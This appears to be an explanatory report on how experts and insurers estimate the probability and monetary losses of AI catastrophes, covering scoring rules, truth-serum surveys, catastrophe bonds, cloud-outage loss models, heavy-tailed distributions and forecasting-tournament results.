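|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (honest) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.009900 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.009981 | 0.070 |

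Honest reporting gives a better expected score under both rules, but under the Brier score the difference is only 0.000081. If a penalty of 1 costs the forecaster $1,000, believing 1% and reporting 0.1% costs 8 cents on average. That understatement also lowers the estimate of expected annual losses from $20 billion to $2 billion. By comparison, a forecaster who believes 50% and reports 40% would lose $10 on average.

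The logarithmic score penalizes errors near zero more heavily, so the penalty for the same understatement is about 0.014, or $14. But its penalties have no upper limit, so a forecaster who reported 0% for an event that then happened would owe an infinite sum.

These are averages, but 99 times out of 100 the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score, which matters in a contest that rewards only the top scorer. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that no number of events is enough to make contestants roughly honest, although many people have assumed otherwise.

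### When nobody can pay

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee only cares about the score if the firm survives, in which case the best answer is zero. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem. Someone who believes the chance is 10% gets a perfect Brier score by reporting 0%, because nobody will be there to score the forecast if it is wrong.

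Lehmann points out that a proper rule stays proper if the organiser checks only some of the answers, for example by repeating one of ten scientific studies whose results the experts have tried to predict. In that example, the choice of which study to repeat doesn't depend on its result. The difficulty with a forecast of extinction is that it can only be checked if extinction hasn't happened.

It is also hard to pay experts for accurate forecasts about 2100, even if everyone survives. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 2100 is worth about $27 today, and many of the experts will be dead by then. The organiser could pay experts now and reclaim the money if the catastrophe never comes, but would have to collect it decades later from them or their heirs.

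### Reciprocal scoring: predicting another group's answer

An organiser who scores forecasters against one another can pay them as soon as they have all answered. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and paying each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same.

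The same rule can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it gets the same figure, 500 million is the only stable answer. The organiser therefore has to recruit at least some people who would work hard anyway.

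Forecasters may also leave out information that only they have. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, does better to write "lynx". Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A confidential test result at an AI company would be harder to find. If each person's chance of learning it is 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time.

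Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They told one group that the five best Brier scores would win $100 each. A second group could win the same prizes by most closely matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people chosen for an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. They drew the third group's winners at random.

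The second group's median forecasts were about as accurate as the first's, and both were more accurate than the third's. On a secondary measure that also used the forecasters' ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first. But Lehmann notes that the second group was predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, whom they may have seen as a good guide to the truth. In the full method, two similar groups would predict each other's forecasts.

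None of the ten questions was about a rare catastrophe. Lehmann cites an experiment by Atanasov and others on low-probability events. It used a related method, which scores people against a combination of other people's forecasts. Compared with offering no reward for accuracy, this method improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Nobody can directly check what the policies would have done, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000, near the top of the range they considered likely. They predicted about 110,000 for 2021, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of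 September. The teams' agreement was therefore weak evidence that their figures were right.

Shared errors are a particular danger with AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A superforecaster scored on how closely they matched other superforecasters would have done well by answering 2%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of the risk. Reciprocal scoring would penalise them for that mistake even if they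 were right about AI.

### The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, is meant to protect people who hold minority views. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will choose each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as:

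score = ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares predicted for it)

An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the group predicted. The full version also scores the predictions.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of the $2 trillion attack is above 1 in 1,000. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each of them predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or 0.289, so "yes" scores ln(0.4/0.289) = +0.33. The geometric mean for "no" is 0.663, so "no" scores ln(0.6/0.663) = −0.10.

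The "no" experts lost, but they still had reason to answer honestly. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so the "no" camp expects more "no" answers than the "yes" camp does. The table shows the scores each camp would expect if it trusted its own prediction of the split and knew the other camp's prediction.

| Expert's real view | Share they expect to say yes | Score they expect for "yes" | Score they expect for "no" |
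|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | 20% | −0.18 | +0.09 |

Prelec proved that answering honestly is each respondent's best strategy if everyone else is honest and certain assumptions hold. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists these assumptions, which include a large group, shared starting beliefs, and conditional independence, which roughly means that respondents' opinions are separate pieces of evidence. AI experts who read the same papers probably violate conditional independence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the method can fail with only three respondents, and that the reward for honesty shrinks when people already know how the group tends to answer. Published surveys of AI researchers could have that effect.

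Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were invented. In some groups, the third of participants with the best truth-serum scores won $25. These groups claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group, and about as many real ones, even when they also earned 10 cents for each item they claimed to know. The researchers had told these groups that the scoring rewarded honesty, which alone might have changed their answers. But in another experiment, people who received no explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

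That is good evidence about honesty on questions people can answer from memory, but it doesn't show that the serum improves forecasts. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that their use "cannot be recommended yet", because the evidence is sparse and weak. Most of the methods are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay.

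The Bayesian truth serum can't correct an honest mistake that everyone shares. If all 100 experts answered no and predicted that everyone would answer no, each would score ln(1/1) = 0, whether or not they were right.

### Trout's plan for fees on developers

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using the truth serum to set a tax-like fee on AI developers. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government scheme covering disasters too large for private insurers. The developer would pay the fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

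The government would write the questions, such as how likely a given disaster is within a given period for a model of a given size. It would also estimate the harm from each disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey. Trout says this would be cheaper than having inspectors uncover what developers know, and developers could report a risk without revealing the secrets behind it. The US scheme for nuclear power set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so operators couldn't lower their fees by running the plant more safely.

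Developers would have a motive to understate the risk. Suppose the fee is the average of 100 probability estimates multiplied by a $2 trillion loss, and everyone believes the chance is 1 in 1,000. The fee is then $2 billion, and a developer that answers zero instead lowers its own fee by $20 million. The truth serum would deter this only if lying cost the developer more than $20 million. Trout suggests either making the payments very large or leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. The second option costs less, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk, since their answers would still raise competitors' fees.

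Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Participants couldn't run their own surveys of experts just before the official one, because the serum relies on people predicting the group's answers from what they privately know. The survey would have to offer ranges, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", because the serum compares how often people pick the same answer. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

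### Do underwriters estimate better because they can lose money?

Insurers lose money if they set premiums too low and lose customers if they set them too high. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that this pressure could make them better than government agencies at regulating AI risk. Nuclear insurers had too few accidents to rely on statistics, so they modelled the causes of accidents and sent engineers to inspect plants. Karger and colleagues also found in their experiment that even a small chance of winning $100 made forecasts more accurate, so money does seem to increase effort. But the experiment's questions were to be settled within weeks, while an insurer covering a 1-in-1,000 event will probably go decades without a claim, even if its premium is far too low.

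Competition can also favor an estimate that is too low. Suppose the true expected annual loss on a policy is $10 million, and five insurers estimate it at $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $50 million. The median is right, but the customer buys from the insurer that estimated $2 million. This is the winner's curse, and Trout expects it to affect AI developers too, because the most successful are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Insurers often charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves against this.

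In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at an AI insurance company, cites critics' examples of insurers underpricing risk to win market share. Trout's preferred solution is a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally one the developers own jointly. This insurer would face no pressure to undercut rivals, but it would also have no competitors who might expose a bad estimate.

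An insurer also can't lose more money than it has. If an insurer with $10 billion covers a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $2 trillion loss, the expected annual loss is $2 billion, but the insurer's own expected loss is only $10 million. It has good reason to estimate the chance of a ruinous event, but no financial reason to care whether the damage would be $50 billion or $2 trillion.

A legal cap on liability has a similar effect. Trout argues that because bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover, a cap is still an improvement if it is well above what developers could pay and they must carry insurance. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the US nuclear scheme, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the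 government covers the rest. Under the same arrangement for AI, the two private layers would cover less than 1% of a $2 trillion loss.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid the insolvency problem by collecting the money in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes them for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, or coupon. If a pre-agreed trigger occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation.

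Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so the bonds would pay a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million. That is at most 1% of the damage from the $50 billion outage. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

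The coupon would be a poor guide to the probability. By Reti and Weil's formula, a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 4% plus an extra payment of twice that, or an expected loss of 2% plus an extra payment of five times that. Both multiples are within the historical range for catastrophe bonds. Investors would probably want a larger extra payment than usual for AI, because a catastrophe would also bring down the price of AI shares. Reti and Weil suggest that a failure to sell the bonds would indicate that the risk is higher than developers or regulators think, but the bonds might also fail to sell because investors distrust the trigger.

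The trigger for payment could be a court award, total AI-related losses across the industry, or a measurable event such as an AI gaining control of resources above a set amount. Courts are accurate but slow. A measurable event allows quick payment, but investors would be estimating the chance of that event rather than the chance of harm. One reader objected that the catastrophes people worry about most would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". Investors who expected that would have no reason to include those catastrophes in the price.

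## How are the losses from an AI catastrophe estimated?

Calculating an expected loss requires an estimate of the damage as well as a probability. Firms that model hurricanes for insurers estimate the damage in steps. They model the storm's wind speeds, identify the buildings in its path, and estimate the share of each building's value that the storm destroys. They then estimate the cost to the economy, including repairs and lost trade, and how much of that cost insurers owe under their policies.

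Most of this chain also applies to an AI-aided attack. A firm that can't reach its cloud provider loses the same sales whether an AI agent, a flood or an engineer's mistake shut down the servers. The cause matters mainly at the start of the chain, where an attacker may prolong the outage by destroying backups, and at the end, where an insurance policy may cover some causes but not others.

### A cloud outage, step by step

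*Cloud Down* (2018), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, applies the chain to the United States. In its main scenario, a leading cloud provider fails in all its regions at once, and its customers get their service back between the third and sixth day.

The modellers had little data on long outages. Of 74 documented outages at four providers between 2009 and 2015, only five lasted a day and a half or more, and the longest lasted three and a half days. The modellers therefore assumed that nobody would regain service during the first half of the outage and that service would then return at a steady rate.

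Lloyd's and AIR next needed to know which firms depended on the provider. Insurers rarely ask their customers this, so a common shortcut is to assume that a provider with 30% of the market serves 30% of an insurer's customers. Lloyd's and AIR tested the shortcut on Dyn, an internet directory service with about 4% of its market, which had an outage in 2016. When they drew random samples of 100 firms, only about a fifth of the samples contained exactly the four Dyn customers that the shortcut predicts, and another fifth contained six or more. Where possible, they instead matched individual firms to providers, using clues such as internet records and job adverts. For one hypothetical insurance portfolio, the estimated average loss was $850 million using this matching and $1.1 billion using market shares.

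Counting how many firms depend on the cloud can also be misleading if the biggest firms rely on it most. In a study by the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, only 11% of companies depended on the cloud for critical functions, but Computer Weekly reports that the figure was 64% when weighted by revenue.

Lloyd's and AIR estimated a firm's daily loss by multiplying its daily turnover by the share of business that its industry does online and by the industry's gross profit margin. They used the margin because a firm that sells nothing also saves the cost of producing the goods. Some firms reduce the loss by switching to another provider or to paper. The modellers assumed that half of firms with turnover under $1 billion and a fifth of larger firms would fail to switch within a week. They also assumed that those that succeeded would cut their losses by 40% on average.

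In the study's example, a firm loses $1 a day at first. After two days it starts using a backup plan, which cuts the loss to $0.60 a day, and after five days it regains service. Its losses then shrink steadily to zero over the next day. The total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6, or $4.10, which is 4.1 times the initial daily loss. The table applies this calculation to a wholesaler whose turnover of $365 million a year and profit margin of 25% are invented. The other figures come from the study.

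| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily turnover | $365 million ÷ 365 | $1 million |
| Initial daily loss | $1 million × 27.7% online × 25% margin | $69,250 |
| Loss from the whole outage | $69,250 × 4.1 | about $284,000 |
| Loss after a 12-hour waiting period | $284,000 − half a day's loss | about $249,000 |
| Average insured loss across such firms | $249,000 × 25.3% with cyber insurance | about $63,000 |

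The insurer pays nothing for the waiting period, which is the first 12 hours. Insurers would owe about 22% of these firms' losses, or less if some claims exceeded the policies' limits.

The study's totals show a similar gap between economic and insured losses. The modellers estimated that if one of the three largest providers went down, US firms would lose $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would owe $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the economic losses from cyber incidents worldwide.

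Anyone who asks experts to estimate a loss has to specify whether to count the economic loss or only the insured loss. The US Treasury, for instance, asks insurers what a terrorist attack would cost them, which may be a small part of what it would cost the country.

### How far to trust the result

Loss estimates can remain very uncertain even after an event. After an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, the cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at between $38 million and $581 million, according to Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025). The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, although the modellers already knew which services had failed and for how long.

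Waiting periods probably reduced the insured loss from the AWS outage. Jain (2025) reports in *AWS outage could represent a moderate cyber re/insurance event* that the disruption lasted 15 to 16 hours and that most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours. A policy with a 12-hour wait would have covered only the last four hours of a 16-hour outage. If the outage had lasted four times as long at the same hourly cost, the policy would have covered 52 hours and 13 times as much loss.

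The hourly cost may change as an outage continues, though. Carrier Management (2025) describes a survey in which more than half of the experts thought a five-day cloud outage would cost at least seven times as much as a one-day outage, while others thought it would cost less than five times as much. Presumably the first group was thinking of firms that run out of stock or cash, and the second of firms that find workarounds.

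*Cloud Down* also counts only the losses of firms that can't reach their own cloud services, and leaves out the losses of their customers and suppliers. The chief executive of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, quoted in CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns*, expects these knock-on effects to make actual losses significantly higher than the centre's own estimate of direct losses.

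The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* describes a model that includes such effects. Its users can vary the initial disruption, the speed of recovery and the links between industries to see which assumption matters most. Suppose an outage cuts freight companies' output by 10%, and retailers lose half a percentage point of output for every point that freight loses. Retail output then falls by 5%, even if the retailers use no cloud services themselves.

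The $50 billion loss assumed for the six-day outage in scenario A is more than three times the highest estimate in *Cloud Down*, even though scenario A disables only one region. Reaching that figure would require much heavier dependence on the cloud than in 2018, large knock-on losses, or both.

### From experts' answers to a distribution

Since any of these assumptions could be wrong, analysts ask experts for quantiles of the loss instead of a single figure and then fit a curve to the answers. They often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It suits losses because they can't be negative and because errors in the assumptions multiply. An expert who overestimates both the number of firms affected and the loss per firm by a factor of two will overestimate the total by a factor of four.

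Suppose an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for scenario A are $8.75 billion, $35 billion and $140 billion. Each is four times the one before. On a bell curve, the 95% point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(4)/1.645, or about 0.84. The average loss is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

35 × e^(0.84²/2) ≈ $50 billion

The average is higher than the median because a few very large losses raise it. Multiplying the probability by the median instead of the average would understate the expected annual loss by 30%.

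Experts' answers are rarely this regular. A lognormal curve has two parameters, so it can match any two quantiles exactly but usually not three. The analyst can choose the curve closest to all three or use a more flexible distribution. The analyst should then show the result to the expert, who may not recognise it as their own view.

Insurers also use the lognormal distribution to model how losses differ between firms in a single event. *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a model of malware attacks that the insurers Beazley and Munich Re built with the broker Gallagher Re. Suppose the average firm loses $1 million and a policy covers only losses above $2 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, about 12% of firms will have a claim, whereas a model that assigned every firm the average loss would predict none.

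Georgiou and the other modellers deliberately chose extreme assumptions, and the worst attack they modelled would cost insurers more than twice the premiums the cyber market collects. They did not give it a probability because they thought no current data could support one.

### How a heavy tail changes the average

The average loss from a catastrophe can depend mainly on losses far above the experts' 95% quantile. The Pareto distribution is the simplest example. If the smallest possible loss is $1 billion, the chance that a loss exceeds z billion dollars is (1/z)^α, where α (alpha) is the tail index and a lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 1.1, about 8% of losses exceed $10 billion, 0.6% exceed $100 billion and 0.05% exceed $1 trillion.

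If α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) billion dollars. If any loss above $1 trillion is counted as exactly $1 trillion, the average is 1 + (1 − 1000^(1−α))/(α − 1) billion dollars, or 1 + ln(1000) billion dollars when α = 1.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average with no cap | Average capped at $1 trillion | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | $2.0 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
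| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | $6.0 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.05 | $1.9 billion | $21 billion | $6.8 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | $2.0 billion | infinite | $7.9 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9 | $2.2 billion | infinite | $11.0 billion | 1 in 500 |

Lowering the index from 1.1 to 1.05 barely changes the median but almost doubles the uncapped average. At an index of 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the average. Each further tenfold range, such as $10 billion to $100 billion, adds the same amount, so the uncapped average is infinite.

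Estimating the tail index α precisely would take a great many recorded losses. The standard error of an estimate from n losses is roughly α/√n. For an index of 1.1 and 100 losses, that is 0.11, which is too large to distinguish 1.1 from 1.05, or from 1, where the average loss is infinite.

An insurer can tolerate this because its policies have limits, and the capped averages for indexes of 1.1 and 1.05 differ by only 14%. A government has no such limit. Real losses can't be infinite, since there is only so much to destroy, but somebody has to decide where to cap them. Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion increases the average from $6.0 billion to $7.8 billion at an index of 1.1, and from $7.9 billion to $12.5 billion at an index of 1.

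The same problem affects the expert's three quantiles for scenario A. Suppose the analyst keeps the lognormal curve up to $140 billion but uses a Pareto tail with an index of 1.1 for the top 5% of losses. The curve still matches all three answers, but the average rises from $50 billion to about $116 billion. An organiser who cares about the average should ask about the tail directly, for example how likely the loss is to exceed $1 trillion if the attack happens.

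### Putting a value on deaths

An engineered disease or an attack that disabled hospitals would also kill people. To include deaths in a monetary estimate of losses, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values above $10 million.

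Valued at $13 million each, 1,000 deaths would add $13 billion to the cost of the cloud outage. A disease that killed 10 million people would cost $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Insurers would owe far less, because life insurers pay the sum named in the policy and courts base compensation on things like lost earnings.

The method doesn't work for human extinction. Multiplying 8 billion people by $13 million gives $104 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output, but nobody would or could pay that sum. Someone who gives up $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death doesn't have $13 million to avoid certain death. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. How much their lives should count is an ethical question that studies of people's spending can't answer.

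The value of a statistical life is still useful for small changes in the risk of extinction. If a safety measure reduced each person's chance of dying this way by 1 in a million, the same rate implies that each American would pay $13 for it, or about $4.4 billion in total. That is a reasonable lower limit on what the measure is worth to Americans, since it counts only the value they put on their own survival.

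Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, points out that insurers would pay nothing if AI wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. An estimate of insured losses would therefore be zero for extinction, the most harmful outcome.

### One failure, many policies

Insurers can usually predict their total claims well even though they can't predict which customers will claim. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 25 in a year is below 1 in 50,000, so $250 million would almost always cover a year's claims.

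Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that claims arise only when it fails. The expected annual loss is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails, so it needs 40 times as much capital. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that volatile losses strain the industry's capacity because insurers have to hold larger buffers against them. The insurer has to pay whoever provides the extra capital, so it charges a higher premium even though the average loss hasn't changed.

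Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation. They limit it for natural disasters by spreading their business across regions, but a cloud provider or an AI model has customers everywhere. One failure can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Firms that lost sales might claim on their cyber insurance, the provider on its professional liability insurance, and the provider's directors on their own liability insurance if shareholders sued. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

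### What insurers covered in late 2026

Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI models whose performance declines over time, and Armilla launched an AI liability policy with Lloyd's backing in April 2025. Leung and colleagues call this affirmative cover, because the insurer states publicly that it covers the AI risk. They also describe standard exclusions that Verisk drafted, which insurers can add to general liability policies to avoid covering losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence".

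*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that such exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help a robust market for AI insurance develop in the United States.

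Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how this could lead to disputed claims. An insurer might treat the attack in scenario A as an ordinary cyberattack, or argue that the loss arose out of AI because the criminals used an AI agent. The insured part of the same $50 billion loss could be about $10 billion, using the proportion in *Cloud Down*, or close to nothing if exclusions applied. Anyone estimating insured losses therefore needs to know the policy wording as well as the scenario.

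Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for a planned public share sale. The prospectus warns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

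Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic buys cover and knows what insurers have offered it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has already had one large loss that its insurance didn't fully pay for, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks was also small. In October 2025, Semafor cited disputed figures of up to $300 million, which would pay for at most 0.6% of a $50 billion outage.

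## What have expert exercises on AI catastrophe found?

Since 2022, several organisations have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. The experts' answers for the years up to 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Most of these figures can't be compared directly because the organisations defined a catastrophe in very different ways.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held this tournament from June to October 2022. The organisers wrote 59 questions about long-term risks to humanity, and 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on those risks took part. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group later merged with an expert group to argue and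 forecast again. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions and gave prizes for good written arguments.

In this exercise, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing one by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

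It is hard to say which group to believe. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. Among them, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants later complained that others had made little effort, and said they had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

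The organisers asked about outcomes and left participants to imagine how AI might cause them. Some participants borrowed a chain of steps from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and assigned their own probabilities to them. The background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have pulled answers towards that figure.

The institute also surveyed the public, and the answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, in another. Respondents gave a percentage in one format and odds in the other, and they also saw different example probabilities, so it isn't clear which change had the larger effect. If these medians were estimates of the yearly chance of a $2 trillion loss, the expected annual loss would be $100 billion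 for the first and about $133,000 for the second.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but this time panellists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

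| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In its summary, the institute says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

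An insurer setting a premium now would also need to know how likely rapid and slow progress are. If the chances were 30% and 70%, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.08%, or about 0.36%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the rapid case, so the premium would depend heavily on a forecast of AI progress.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, so they are evidently not sceptical about every kind of harm from AI.

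These figures are weak evidence of the chance of a $100 billion loss, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold. The two thresholds would be equivalent only if each death counted as a $2 billion loss, about 150 times the $13 million value of a statistical life used earlier. A forecaster who expects one serious AI-related accident in the next 24 years can answer "yes" without considering financial losses.

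Panellists did estimate the financial losses from one kind of harm, cybercrime that victims report to the FBI. These losses came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median expert also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion. These losses are much easier to forecast than those from an unprecedented catastrophe, because the panellists could start from past figures.

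### Epidemics

The institute also used conditional forecasts in an earlier study. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked how that chance would change in 13 scenarios, each with AI reaching a different level of ability, and how far safeguards would reduce it.

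In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In a scenario where AI gave many non-experts dangerous laboratory skills, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

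OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, a few months before the study came out, though most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. The 1.5% estimate is conditional, so it doesn't depend on the panel's guess about timing. But people who were wrong by five years or more about what AI could do may also be wrong about the consequences.

The participants were not asked to estimate the damage in dollars. At $13 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $1.3 trillion, so raising the yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5% would add at least $15.6 billion to the expected annual loss. The increase could be many times larger because 100,000 deaths was only the survey's minimum.

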